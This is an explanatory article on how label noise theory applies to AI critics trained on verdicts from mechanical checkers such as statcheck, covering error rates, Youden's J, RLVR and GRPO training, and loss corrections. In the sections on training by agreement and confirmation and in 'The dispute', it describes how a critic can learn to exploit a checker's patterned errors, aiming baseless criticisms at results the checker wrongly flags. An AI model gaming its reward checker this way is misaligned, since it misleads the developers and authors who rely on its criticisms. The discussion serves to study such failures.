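# Label noise theory for critics trained on rewards from mechanical checkers

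## How a mechanical checker trains a critic, and the two ways it can be wrong

In machine learning, a critic is a model trained to detect or locate flaws in a piece of work. A critic of research takes a scientific paper as input and returns a verdict or a list of objections. Training it requires a signal that separates good criticism from bad, which is hard to obtain for research. In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) collected 23,215 objections to 989 conference submissions and used a large language model to judge which of them rested on correct premises and threatened a main claim. They first compared the model's judgements with those of three human experts on 226 objections. The correlation between the model and the experts was only about 0.6, roughly the same as among the experts themselves. The model labelled 45% of the objections as having incorrect premises.

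A mechanical checker is a program that tests one fixed property of a piece of work and either flags the work or passes it. It may recompute a statistic, run a test or compare two numbers. It needs no expert and gives the same answer every time, but it can be wrong in two ways, by flagging sound work or by passing work with real flaws. A critic trained on the checker's verdicts learns from these errors too. Label noise theory, the study of learning from labels that are partly wrong, describes how the errors should affect the critic, provided that they meet certain conditions.

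### A checker that recomputes p-values

The running example is modelled on statcheck, a free program by Michèle Nuijten and Sacha Epskamp that looks for reporting errors in psychology papers. Papers normally report a significance test as a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which reflect the amount of data) and a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect. The first two numbers determine the third. statcheck finds results printed in the standard format of the American Psychological Association, recomputes each p-value and compares it with the printed one. Its manual, *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*, gives the example "t(48) = 1.02, p < .05". The recomputed p-value is .31, so the program flags the result as an error, and also as a decision error because the correction makes a significant finding non-significant.

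In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) ran the program on more than 250,000 p-values. Half of the papers that used significance tests contained at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight contained an inconsistency large enough that it may have affected the conclusion.

Some mismatches, however, are benign discrepancies, which the checker flags although nothing is wrong. P-values produce several sorts, the simplest of which comes from rounding. *Willingness to Share Research Data*, a study of reporting quality, discusses the result "t(15) = 2.3; p = 0.034". Recomputing from 2.3 gives .0362, but the researchers may have used an unrounded statistic anywhere between 2.25 and 2.35, so the correct p-value could be anywhere from .033 to .040. statcheck allows for this and lets such results pass, while a cruder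 program would flag them.

One-tailed tests are harder to check. A researcher who predicted the direction of an effect may count only extreme results in that direction, which halves the p-value. For example, "t(28) = 1.80, p = .041" is correct for a one-tailed test, but statcheck assumes two tails by default, so it recomputes .083 and flags the result. An optional setting searches the whole text for "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional" and, if it finds one of these words, accepts any result that would be consistent as a one-tailed test. This removes some false flags, but it also accepts p-values halved by mistake if one of these words appears anywhere in the paper.

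STATCHECK also mishandles adjusted p-values. A researcher who runs three tests has three chances of a fluke, and the Bonferroni correction compensates by multiplying each p-value by three. A p-value of .012 becomes .036, but the paper reports it next to a test statistic that still yields .012. *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016) identifies this inability to handle corrected p-values as an important flaw.

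The program misses real flaws for equally ordinary reasons. It usually cannot find results in tables, and it misses results written with square brackets instead of round ones. According to its website, it detects about 60% of the significance tests in typical psychology journals. It can also read a result and still miss the flaw. The manual describes a paper that claims a significant difference based on "t(99) = 1.95, p = .05". The recomputed p-value is .054, which contradicts the claim, but the program doesn't flag it because .054 correctly rounds to .05. Nor does the program detect that researchers chose the wrong test if they reported it accurately, because all three numbers agree.

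Whether the program is wrong in these cases depends on what counts as a flaw. The manual advises authors who correct their p-values to report the whole result consistently, so a strict reader could call the Bonferroni mismatch a reporting flaw and the flag correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of research on faulty reward programs, makes the same point about mathematics, where a right answer reached by invalid steps is an error only if the designer wanted valid reasoning. In the running example, a flaw is a mistake that the authors would have to correct, either in the reported result or in the claim resting directly on it. A legitimate adjustment is not a flaw. A different definition would change the program's error rates.

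### Error rates, the transition matrix and J

Let X stand for an item, here one reported result with the text around it. Its true label Y is 1 if the item has a flaw and 0 if it does not. The checker's verdict, written Ỹ, is 1 if the checker flags the item and 0 if it does not. Two numbers describe how the verdict departs from the truth:

- the false-positive rate, α = P(Ỹ = 1 | Y = 0), is the share of items without a flaw that the checker flags;
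- the false-negative rate, β = P(Ỹ = 0 | Y = 1), is the share of items with a flaw that the checker fails to flag.

The scheme must also cover results that the program cannot parse, such as those in tables. If they count as "not flagged", every flaw in a table adds to β. If they are left out of the training data, the measured β is lower, but the critic gets no training on tables.

Take α = 0.30 and β = 0.10. Both values are invented, chosen for easy arithmetic, and they make the checker much worse than statcheck, whose website claims an accuracy between 96.2% and 99.9% on the results it extracts. The noise transition matrix T sets out the probability of each verdict for each true label:

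| | Not flagged (Ỹ = 0) | Flagged (Ỹ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No flaw (Y = 0) | 1 − α = 0.70 | α = 0.30 |
| Flaw (Y = 1) | β = 0.10 | 1 − β = 0.90 |

Each row of T adds up to 1. Youden's index, J = 1 − α − β, measures the strength of the signal left in the verdicts. The checker flags 90% of flawed items and 30% of sound ones, so J is 0.60, the difference between the two entries in the right-hand column. J is also the determinant of T. A perfect checker has J = 1. At J = 0 the checker flags sound and flawed items equally often, so its verdicts carry no information. When J is negative, a flag is evidence that the item is sound.

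Suppose that 200 of 1,000 reported results have a flaw. The checker flags 180 of those 200, and also 240 of the 800 sound results. More than half of its 420 flags are false, although α is only 0.30, because the share of flags that are false (the false discovery rate) depends on how common flaws are as well as on the checker.

### Errors that depend only on the truth, and errors that follow a pattern

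The matrix T gives average rates. It does not settle which sound items the checker flags. The standard theory closes this gap with an assumption: once the true label is fixed, nothing else about the item affects the chance of an error. In symbols,

P(Ỹ | X, Y) = P(Ỹ | Y).

Errors of this sort are class-conditional noise. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2021) traces the idea to Angluin and Laird (1988), who gave every label the same chance of being wrong. *Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Natarajan, Tewari and colleagues, lets the chance differ between the two classes, as α and β do. Under class-conditional noise, every sound result in the running example has a 30% chance of being flagged, whether the test was one-tailed or two-tailed, corrected or not.

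This assumption can apply even to a deterministic checker, which always gives the same result the same verdict, because the assumption concerns what the critic can tell from its input. The digits an author dropped in rounding are not on the page, so a false flag that depends on them is close to random from the critic's side. It is not completely random, because a statistic printed with one decimal is more exposed to such flags than one printed with three. False flags on one-tailed tests are easier for the critic to predict when the words "one-tailed" are on the page.

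Suppose two checkers each miss a random 10% of flaws. The first flags each sound result with probability 0.30, regardless of its features. The second flags all sound results that report a one-tailed or adjusted p-value, which make up 30% of sound results, and no others. Both checkers have the same α, β, T and J (0.60), but a critic could learn from the second checker's verdicts to flag any result described as one-tailed or corrected.

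Noise is instance-dependent when the probability of an error depends on features of the item as well as on the truth. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) make the corresponding distinction for programs that reward a model's answers. They call an error random if, given the truth, it is independent of both the question and the answer, and systematic if it is a function of them, as when a certain keyword always earns a reward. For a critic, a systematic error is a checker error tied to a recognisable feature of the item or of the critic's output. If such an error makes the checker regularly wrong on a recognisable kind of item, such as one-tailed tests, that kind of item is a blind spot.

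Egashira and colleagues point out that random errors keep the same rates throughout training, whereas the rates of systematic errors can drift as the model learns to trigger or avoid them. A false-positive rate measured at the start of training may therefore not hold by the end.

### Three ways to train on a verdict

The simplest approach is to train the critic as a classifier, with the checker's verdict as the correct answer. The critic estimates the probability that an item has a flaw, and training raises the probability it assigns to the checker's verdict. *ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) trains a critic of computer programs in roughly this way. A test suite runs each program, and the critic learns to predict from the code whether it will pass, with extra terms in the objective for ranking passing programs above failing ones and for naming the type of failure. The critic then sorts candidate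 programs before any are run. With it, the system needed 10.7 test executions per solved repository task, compared with 18.6 for a baseline trained without a critic. The system also discounts the critic's scores whenever they disagree with the tests, which limits the effect of the critic's mistakes but doesn't protect against faulty tests.

Suppose the critic gives a sound result a 0.2 probability of being flawed. Under the usual logarithmic loss, each training example pushes the critic's score (the log-odds) in proportion to the label minus the probability. A correct label of 0 pushes the score down by 0.2 units and a false flag, which is a label of 1, pushes it up by 0.8, so one false flag offsets four correct labels on similar items.

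**Agreement.** In the second arrangement, the critic states a verdict and is rewarded when the checker agrees. This is reinforcement learning, in which a model's outputs are scored and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. When the reward is a program's verdict on each output, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a critic of web pages. The critic gets a list of requirements and the page's source code, and predicts which requirements the page meets. The labels come from browser tests and are never part of the critic's input. The critic's reward is its accuracy on the failed requirements plus its accuracy on the satisfied ones, minus 1. This is Youden's index again, calculated with the test results in place of the truth. After 15 training steps, the reward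 also includes how much the page improves, as measured by the same browser tests, when a model revises it on the critic's advice.

Suppose a page meets three of five requirements, but the tests wrongly fail one of the three. A critic that judges all five correctly scores 2/3 + 1 − 1, or about 0.67, while one that repeats the tests' mistake scores 1.

The usual way of comparing answers in training makes a checker error more damaging. Under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Gupta and Joshi describe as commonly used with RLVR, the model gives several answers to the same item, and each answer is weighted by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a critic judges one sound result eight times and is right six times. If the checker's verdict is correct, each right answer gets +0.58 and each wrong answer gets −1.73. If the checker wrongly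 flags the result, all eight signs reverse, so each right answer gets −0.58 and each wrong answer gets +1.73.

The critic can also earn a reward by writing a specific criticism that the checker tests and confirms. For a research paper, the criticism might be that a p-value in the second experiment does not match its test statistic. The closest existing examples come from work on computer code. In *ATGen* (2025), a model writes a test for a faulty program and earns part of its reward when the program fails the test. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) trains an "Auditor" to write a test on which a repaired program gives a wrong answer. To guard against worthless tests, the Auditor is rewarded only if its test is valid, and ATGen checks the test's expected output by running a reference program known to be correct. A published paper has no such reference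 version to check a criticism against.

Suppose a critic writes eight criticisms of a paper that has no flaws, each aimed at a different result. If the checker makes no mistake, none of the eight earns a reward, so the rewards don't vary and the critic learns nothing from the paper. If the checker wrongly flags one of the eight results, the criticism aimed at it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, which strongly pushes the critic towards a baseless criticism. When rewards come from labels or agreement, the rate of false flags depends on the data. A critic trained by confirmation chooses which result the checker examines, so it can learn to target the kinds of results that the checker wrongly flags.

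### The dispute

On one view, checker errors can be treated as roughly class-conditional noise. They weaken the training signal and slow learning, but they don't change the signal's direction as long as J is positive, and anyone who knows α and β can correct for them. Egashira and colleagues find that most earlier analyses of RLVR assume random errors, and they reject that assumption. They argue that practical checkers err in patterns, which a model can learn as it would any other rewarded behavior. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and also conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. Four questions divide the two views. Do real checkers err at random, given the true label? Do trained models learn patterned errors? Can an audit, meaning a sample of items whose true labels someone establishes by careful examination, measure the error rates well enough to be useful?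 Is effort better spent on correcting the training signal or on repairing the checker?

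## The first view: random errors shift a critic's threshold but keep its ranking

The case for treating checker errors as noise starts from a short calculation. Let η(x), the posterior, be the probability that an item has a flaw given everything the critic can see of it, and let η̃(x) be the probability that the checker flags the same item. A flag can arise in two ways. Either the item has a flaw and the checker catches it, or the item is sound and the checker flags it by mistake. Under class-conditional noise these events have probabilities 1 − β and α whatever the item looks like, so

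η̃(x) = (1 − β)η(x) + α(1 − η(x)) = α + Jη(x).

Natarajan and colleagues derive this formula in a proof. In the running example it becomes η̃ = 0.30 + 0.60η, which rises from 0.30 when a result is certainly sound to 0.90 when it is certainly flawed.

A critic trained as a classifier on the verdicts learns η̃ instead of η. Under logarithmic loss, flagged items push the critic's probability up and unflagged items push it down. These pushes balance when the probability equals the share of similar items that the checker flags, which is η̃. A well-trained critic will therefore give a plainly sound result a 30% chance of being flawed.

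That probability is badly wrong, but the ranking is still correct. Results with true probabilities of 0.05, 0.40 and 0.90 receive 0.33, 0.54 and 0.84. Each gap is J times its original size, so the order stays the same as long as J is above 0. If an editor has time to recheck only the 50 most suspicious results in a journal, this critic would, given enough data, pick the same 50 as one trained on correct labels.

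### The shifted threshold

A classifier normally flags an item when its estimated probability exceeds 1/2. For a critic that fits the verdicts, this means α + Jη > 1/2, or

η(x) > (1/2 − α)/J.

In the running example, the threshold is 0.20/0.60, or 1/3. The critic flags any result with more than a one-in-three chance of a flaw, so it flags too many results.

The direction of the shift depends only on which error rate is larger. The threshold is below 1/2 when 1 − 2α < 1 − α − β, or equivalently when α > β. Swapping the rates to α = 0.10 and β = 0.30 raises the threshold to 2/3, so the critic under-flags. If the rates are equal, the threshold stays at 1/2 however noisy the checker is, as long as J is positive. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the same result for three labels, where symmetric noise doesn't move the boundaries between them.

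To illustrate the shift, we can divide the 1,000 reported results of the running example into three groups by how they look to the critic. The chance of a flaw is 4% in a group of 700, 40% in a group of 200, and 92% in a group of 100, for the same total of 200 flaws as before. A critic trained on true labels flags only the last group. It catches 92 flaws, raises 8 false alarms and makes 116 mistakes in all, including the flaws it misses. A critic trained on the verdicts also flags the middle group, because η̃ there is 0.54. It catches 172 flaws but raises 128 false alarms, and makes 156 mistakes in all. That is still fewer than the 260 made by the checker that supplied its labels, because the checker's random mistakes average out over items that look alike.

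The threshold can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If α = 0.55 and β = 0.05, J is 0.40 and the threshold is −0.125. Every item has η̃ above 1/2, so the critic flags everything and its verdicts don't separate flawed items from sound ones. Its scores still rank the items correctly, running from 0.55 for certainly sound items to 0.95 for certainly flawed ones. Much of the literature excludes such checkers by assumption. In *Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) assume that each true label is more likely to be recorded correctly than as any one of the others. With two labels, that requires α and β each to be below 1/2, which is stronger than J > 0.

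When β exceeds 1/2, the critic flags nothing. Real checkers may be closer to this case than to the other. If the roughly 40% of significance tests that statcheck cannot find count as "not flagged", and flaws are as common among them as among the rest, β is at least 0.40. With β = 0.42 and α = 0.02, for instance, the critic flags only results that are more than 86% likely to have a flaw. This calculation treats the tests statcheck misses as a random 40%, which is doubtful if the critic can tell a table from running text.

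Some users will want a threshold other than 1/2, perhaps because they regard a missed flaw as worse than a false alarm. The same algebra shows that a critic that flags when η̃ exceeds t is flagging when η exceeds (t − α)/J. Anyone who knows α and β can undo this shift. *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2018) extends the theory to cases where the two kinds of error are weighted unequally.

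### Which comparisons between critics survive

The oldest result in this field concerns choosing between rules. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) imagined a customs official learning to recognise smugglers from past inspections, some of which missed a hidden stash or blamed an innocent traveller. Each label is wrong with the same probability r, below 1/2, whether or not the traveller is a smuggler, and errors are independent. They proved that the official can simply pick the candidate rule that disagrees least often with the noisy labels.

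Their proof uses a linear relation much like the one for η̃. A rule that is wrong on a share d of items disagrees with the noisy labels on a share r + d(1 − 2r), where 1 − 2r is J when both error rates equal r. If r is 0.20, the true rule disagrees with 20% of the labels, and a rule that is wrong on one item in ten disagrees with 26%. With enough examples, this difference becomes detectable. The theorem shows only that the examples contain enough information. Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can still be computationally intractable, even for simple kinds of rule.

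When α and β differ, counting disagreements can lead to selecting the wrong critic. The table compares the two critics from the three-group example, first against the truth and then against the checker's verdicts. The balanced error is the average of a critic's own false-positive and false-negative rates.

| | Flags the top 100 results | Flags the top 300 results |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes, against the truth | 116 | 156 |
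| Disagreements with the checker | 350 | 334 |
| Balanced error, against the truth | 0.275 | 0.150 |
| Balanced error, against the checker | 0.411 | 0.362 |

On plain error counts, the truth favours the first critic and the checker favours the second. On balanced error, both favour the second. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation (Full Version)*, proved that this agreement is no accident. In the notation used here, their result is

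balanced error against the checker = K × (true balanced error) + (1 − K)/2.

K is 1 minus the false discovery rate, minus the share of unflagged items that have a flaw. In the example it is 1 − 240/420 − 20/580, or about 0.39. K is positive whenever J is, and it is the same for every critic. So if one critic has a lower balanced error than another against the verdicts, it also has a lower balanced error against the truth.

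The same formula holds for the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen flawed item scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half. A critic that ranks the three groups correctly has an AUC of 0.88 against the truth but only 0.65 against the verdicts. A developer who tests critics on held-out verdicts will therefore underestimate all of them but still choose the best one.

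Balanced error has this property because a critic minimises it by flagging items whose probability of a flaw exceeds the overall share of flawed items, which is 0.20 in the example. An item with η = 0.20 has η̃ = 0.42, which is also the share of all items that the checker flags. We can therefore find the right threshold from the noisy data without knowing α or β. Menon and colleagues also prove that no other measure has a single best threshold that can be found this way for every possible corruption, though some do in particular cases, such as accuracy when the two error rates are equal.

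But balanced error is not always the right goal. With one flaw for every four sound results, it gives one missed flaw the same weight as four false alarms, and authors who have to answer the false alarms might prefer a different balance.

### The cost in data

Random errors slow learning because they bring the flag rates of different items closer together. If one kind of result has a flaw 20% of the time and another 40% of the time, a critic trained on true labels has to detect a gap of 0.20. The checker flags these results at rates of 0.42 and 0.54, so a critic trained only on its verdicts has to detect a gap of 0.12. Chance variation in a measured rate falls with the square root of the number of items, so detecting a gap J times as wide takes roughly 1/J² times as many items. This is about 2.8 times as many at J = 0.60, as in this example, 1.2 times at J = 0.90, and 25 times at J = 0.20.

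The theorems contain the same factor, 1/J². Angluin and Laird's lemmas show that (2/s²)ln(2N/δ) examples are enough, where N is the number of candidate rules, δ is the acceptable chance of failure and s is the acceptable error multiplied by 1 − 2r. With 1,000 rules, an acceptable error of 10% and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 2,100 examples when r is close to zero and 5,900 when r is 0.20. *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2018) bounds the error of a learner that corrects for the noise. The bound grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2r) and shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the sample needed for a given error again grows as 1/J².

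These amounts of data are sufficient, and 2.8 is a rule of thumb rather than a forecast. Noisy labels can compare much less favourably with perfect ones. If labels are never wrong and one of the 1,000 rules is exactly right, a single contradiction eliminates a rule, and about 100 examples are enough. Learning to rank also takes more data when flaws are rare. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) gives an error bound for AUC proportional to 1/K. If only 2% of results had flaws, K would fall from 0.39 to about 0.05, while J would stay at 0.60.

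Experiments with artificial noise are consistent with this view. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan and colleagues randomly flipped labels in a two-dimensional benchmark and trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, without correcting for the noise. Its accuracy on the true labels was 90.8% with no flips, 90.6% with 20% of each class flipped and 88.5% with 40% flipped. Accuracy fell more on harder data sets. On one with 270 records, a method designed for noisy labels scored 83.0% with 20% flips but 57.0% with 40%, close to the 55.6% from always guessing the larger class. On another with 2,086 records, the same method fell from 82.5% to 63.5%. Going from 20% to 40% flips cuts J from 0.6 to 0.2, which requires nine times as much data by the 1/J² rule.

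Mechanical checkers can often produce enough extra labels to make up for the noise, which is a large part of the first view's appeal. Even if J were only 0.60, the 250,000 verdicts that Nuijten and colleagues obtained from statcheck would be worth about 90,000 true labels by the same rule, far more than experts are likely to produce by hand. The extra labels must come from new items, though. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026), which estimates the best scores any classifier could reach on a task, finds that averaging more noisy labels for each item shrinks one part of the estimation error, but rerunning a deterministic checker only repeats the same verdict.

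### What the argument needs

The derivation of η̃ used the same α and β for every item, so it holds only for class-conditional noise. Other kinds of noise can be much harder to learn from. Angluin and Laird showed that a learner can cope with random flips at any rate below 50%. They also considered an adversary who may replace each example, with some fixed probability, by a misleading one, in which case the learner can get within 10% of the truth only if that probability is below about 9%. No one designs a checker to mislead, but its errors need not be random either. Angluin and Laird give a small example in which error rates that vary between items make a wrong rule fit the labels better than the right one.

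The critic must also be able to represent η̃, which has a different shape from η. A simple logistic model, whose probabilities approach 0 and 1 at the extremes, might fit the true labels perfectly but cannot fit verdicts whose probabilities level off at 0.30 and 0.90. Training it on those verdicts may change the weight it gives to different features, and therefore its ranking. Natarajan and colleagues cite a proof by Long and Servedio that a family of boosting methods, which combine many weak classifiers, is inherently ill-suited to random label noise.

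Large neural networks are flexible, but they also tend to fit individual wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues show that networks trained on noisy labels give overconfident probabilities, outside the range the noise allows. In the running example, that would mean scores below 0.30 or above 0.90. Stretching all the scores the same way would preserve the ranking, but memorising particular false flags would change it.

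Finally, J must be above 0. At J = 0 the formula reduces to η̃ = α for every item, so any ranking the critic produces comes from chance. More data does not help, since 1/J² is infinite.

When J is below 0, the ranking reverses. If α and β are both 0.60, J is −0.20 and η̃ falls from 0.60 for certainly sound items to 0.40 for certainly flawed ones. The critic then flags exactly those items that are more likely to be sound than flawed. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) notes that flipping the classifier's labels recovers the lost information, but the verdicts alone don't show whether flipping is needed. A checker that passes 60% of flawed items produces verdicts that look just like those of a checker that passes 60% of sound items. The sign of J therefore has to come from outside knowledge of the checker or from items whose true labels are known.

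## Correcting a critic trained on checker labels

A developer who knows α and β can correct a critic after training. The critic has learned η̃, the probability of a flag, and solving η̃ = α + Jη for η gives

η = (η̃ − α)/J.

In the running example, a result with a score of 0.54 has a true flaw probability of (0.54 − 0.30)/0.60, or 0.40. Flagging only results that score above 0.60 restores the threshold of 1/2 on the true flaw probability. In the three-group example, this cuts the critic's mistakes from 156 to 116, the same number that a critic trained on true labels makes.

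This correction is only as accurate as the critic's estimate of η̃. An overconfident network might give a sound result a score of 0.20, which converts to a probability of −0.17. Many published methods therefore build the correction into training. They assume α and β are known, usually from an audit.

The simplest such method is to weight the two verdicts differently. Natarajan and colleagues give each flagged item the weight (1 − α + β)/2 and each unflagged item (1 + α − β)/2, which are 0.4 and 0.6 in the running example. They prove that a critic's weighted error against the verdicts equals J/2 times its true error, plus a constant that is the same for every critic. Without weights, the critic that flags 300 results had fewer errors against the checker's verdicts than the better critic, which flags 100. With the weights, the better critic has a weighted error of 142.8 and the other has 154.8,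 so they are ranked correctly.

Standard software for weighted logistic regression can apply this method. If the rates are unknown, Natarajan and colleagues suggest tuning the weight by cross-validation, but plain accuracy on held-out verdicts would favour equal weights, so the tuning needs some true labels or another measure. Liu and Tao (2014) point out in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* that the method changes nothing when α equals β, because both weights are then 1/2.

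### Why a simple critic may need more than a new threshold

Equal error rates leave the threshold at 1/2, but they can still ruin a critic that is too simple to represent η̃. Long and Servedio (2010) proved a result about boosting methods based on a convex potential, such as the logarithmic loss. A loss of this kind falls as the score moves towards the correct side, and its curve never bends downwards. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) explain in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* that, as a consequence, even mild symmetric noise can leave a low-capacity classifier, typically a linear one, not much better than random guessing.

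For example, suppose a critic scores each result by a weighted sum of two features and flags it if the score is positive. One flawed result has the features (1, 0), another has (0.05, 0.25), and two more have (0.05, −0.05). Four sound results have the same features with the signs reversed. A critic that uses only the first feature classifies all eight correctly.

Suppose the checker labels each result many times, with an independent 20% chance of error each time. The weights that minimise the logarithmic loss are about 1.64 and 2.60. The last two flawed results then score 0.05 × 1.64 − 0.05 × 2.60, or about −0.05, so the critic passes them and flags their sound counterparts, which makes half of its verdicts wrong.

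With correct labels, the critic could keep raising the first weight until it classified every result correctly. With random label errors, a confident score incurs a large loss whenever the label is wrong, so the first weight stays low and the second feature determines the outcome in hard cases. Neither more data nor a new threshold would help, because the ranking is wrong. A more flexible critic would avoid the problem, and so would this one if the correction were applied during training.

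### Backward correction

Backward correction replaces the loss on each verdict with one that equals the loss on the true label, on average over the checker's random errors. Let ℓ₁ be the critic's loss on an item if the label is "flaw", and ℓ₀ its loss if the label is "no flaw". Let L₁ and L₀ be the corrected losses for a flagged and an unflagged item. The checker flags a flawed item with probability 1 − β and a sound one with probability α, so the corrected losses must satisfy

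(1 − β)L₁ + βL₀ = ℓ₁
αL₁ + (1 − α)L₀ = ℓ₀.

Solving the two equations gives

L₁ = [(1 − α)ℓ₁ − βℓ₀]/J
L₀ = [(1 − β)ℓ₀ − αℓ₁]/J.

Natarajan and colleagues derived this loss for two classes. Patrini and colleagues extended it to any number of classes by multiplying the list of losses by the inverse of T. They named it backward correction because it goes one step back through the noise.

In the running example, a flagged item gets a weight of 1.17 on the "flaw" loss and −0.17 on the "no flaw" loss. An unflagged item gets −0.5 and 1.5. The negative weights compensate for wrong verdicts. For instance, some unflagged items have flaws, and the ordinary loss rewards the critic too much for calling them sound.

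For any critic, the average corrected loss on the checker's verdicts approaches the average loss on true labels as the data grow, but the correction increases the variance. Suppose the critic gives a sound result a 0.2 chance of being flawed, so its true loss is 0.22. The corrected loss is 1.84 if the checker flags the result and −0.47 if it does not. These average 0.22 at the checker's 30% false-positive rate, but they differ by 2.31, compared with 1.39 for the uncorrected losses. The correction always widens this gap by a factor of 1/J, which multiplies the variance by 1/J², or 2.8 here.

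A weaker checker makes the weights extreme. If α is 0.50 and β is 0.40, J is only 0.10 and a flagged item gets weights of 5 and −4. Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing T with the matrix of a perfect checker and inverting the result. This makes the weights less extreme but leaves some of the noise uncorrected.

The negative weights cause a second problem in deep networks. Under the logarithmic loss, each example normally moves the critic's score in proportion to the label minus the critic's probability. Backward correction in effect changes the labels from 1 and 0 to 1.17 and −0.5. No probability can reach −0.5, so an unflagged item keeps lowering the score however low it already is. Among items that look alike, the flagged ones raise the score, and the two effects balance at the true probability.

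A network that can tell every training item apart can lower the loss on each one without trading it off against the others. It can push the probability for each unflagged item towards 0, where the corrected loss falls without limit. The loss is −0.47 at a probability of 0.2, −2.29 at 0.01 and −4.60 at 0.0001. *SIGUA* (2018), a paper on training with noisy labels, reports that backward correction drives the total loss of flexible models below zero and leads to overfitting. It also describes a non-negative version of the correction.

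### Forward correction

Forward correction leaves the verdicts alone and converts the critic's prediction instead. The critic outputs p, its estimate of the true flaw probability. Passing p through T gives the predicted probability of a flag,

q = α + Jp,

and training compares q with the checker's verdict. If p is 0.2, q is 0.42, and the loss is 0.87 if the checker flags the result and 0.54 if it does not. The average loss is lowest when q equals η̃, which happens when p equals η. After training, the developer drops the conversion and uses p.

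Patrini and colleagues prove that the best critic under this loss is also the best critic on true labels. They note that this guarantee is weaker than the one for backward correction, because it doesn't cover the loss of other critics. It also requires a critic that can represent η, which may be easier than representing η̃ because the conversion produces the levelling-off that a simple logistic critic can't.

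The table shows how strongly one training example pushes the critic's score (its log-odds) up or down in the running example.

| | Flagged, p = 0.20 | Not flagged, p = 0.20 | Flagged, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | +0.80 | −0.20 | +0.99 |
| Backward | +0.97 | −0.70 | +1.16 |
| Forward | +0.23 | −0.17 | +0.02 |

Suppose a checker flags 42% of items whose true flaw probability is 0.20. Without correction, the critic's estimate for these items drifts up towards 0.42. Under both forward and backward correction, the upward and downward pushes on the estimate cancel at 0.20. At that point, the pushes are about four times as large under backward correction as under forward correction, so chance variation in the verdicts disturbs the critic more.

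The last column shows another reason why forward correction is usually steadier. When the critic gives a flaw a very low probability, a flag hardly changes that estimate, because a false alarm is much more likely. The loss on any single verdict is also at most 2.30, since q stays between 0.30 and 0.90. However, if the flaw is real, the critic still learns slowly from the flag.

Patrini and colleagues tested both corrections on film reviews, a task with two classes like the running example. They flipped 5% of the labels in one class and 40% in the other. A simple network scored 58.1% without correction, 82.1% with backward correction and 80.9% with forward correction, compared with 86.7% when trained on the original labels. A recurrent network scored 84.7% with forward correction and 83.6% with backward correction.

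The gap was much wider on an image task with 100 categories and a deeper network, though this result comes from a single run. With 20% of each category's labels moved to a neighbouring category, backward correction scored 53.8%, worse than the 63.5% without any correction, and forward correction scored 68.1%. At 60%, where most labels are wrong, the scores were 36.8% for backward correction, 17.1% for none and 68.4% for forward correction. Both methods are optimal with unlimited data, so the paper attributes forward correction's advantage either to numerical problems in inverting T or to the way backward correction reshapes the loss. *Skeptical Deep Learning with Distribution Correction* (2018) reports that a second group's experiments also favoured forward correction.

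These scores all come from runs where T was known exactly. When Patrini and colleagues estimated T from the noisy labels on the 100-category task, forward correction's score fell from 68.4% to 15.9% at the 60% noise level. The drop was smaller on the film reviews, from 80.9% to 73.0% with the simple network.

### Importance reweighting

Importance reweighting keeps the ordinary loss and changes how much each example counts. Take all the results that look alike to the critic. The checker flags a share η̃ of them, but only a share η have a flaw. If each flagged result counts η/η̃ times, the flags carry a total weight of η, just as true labels would. Substituting (η̃ − α)/J for η gives the weight of a flagged item:

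(η̃ − α)/(Jη̃).

An unflagged item should count (1 − η)/(1 − η̃) times, which works out as

(1 − η̃ − β)/(J(1 − η̃)).

When η̃ is 0.60, the true flaw probability is 0.50, and the item has a weight of 0.83 if flagged and 1.25 if unflagged. If a result is certainly sound, η̃ is 0.30 and a flag has a weight of 0, so the critic ignores the flag. If a result is certainly flawed, η̃ is 0.90 and an unflagged item has a weight of 0, because the checker must have missed the flaw. The fixed weights of 0.4 and 0.6 described earlier don't vary with η̃ in this way.

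Liu and Tao prove that this method works with any loss designed for correct labels. The weights are never negative, so a convex loss stays convex and the loss can't fall without limit as it can under backward correction. With accurate values of η̃, α and β, the reweighted critic approaches the best possible critic at the same rate as an ordinary critic trained on true labels, although the bound still contains a factor of 1/J.

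The condition on η̃ is hard to meet. The developer must first train a model to estimate the probability of a flag for every item, then compute the weights, and then train the critic. Small errors in the estimates can matter. A flagged result with η̃ = 0.33 should have a weight of 0.15, but an estimate of 0.40 raises the weight to 0.42. If the first model has memorised a false flag and puts η̃ near 1, the flag gets a weight of 1.17, more than the 1.11 that a flag on a certain flaw should get. An estimate below 0.30 makes a flag's weight negative, and the developer has to set it to zero.

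Liu and Tao found that estimating η̃ with an ordinary probabilistic classifier, such as logistic regression, did not perform well. Another of their methods estimates the densities of flagged and unflagged items around each point. This is practical with few features and a large sample, but a critic that reads research papers has far more features.

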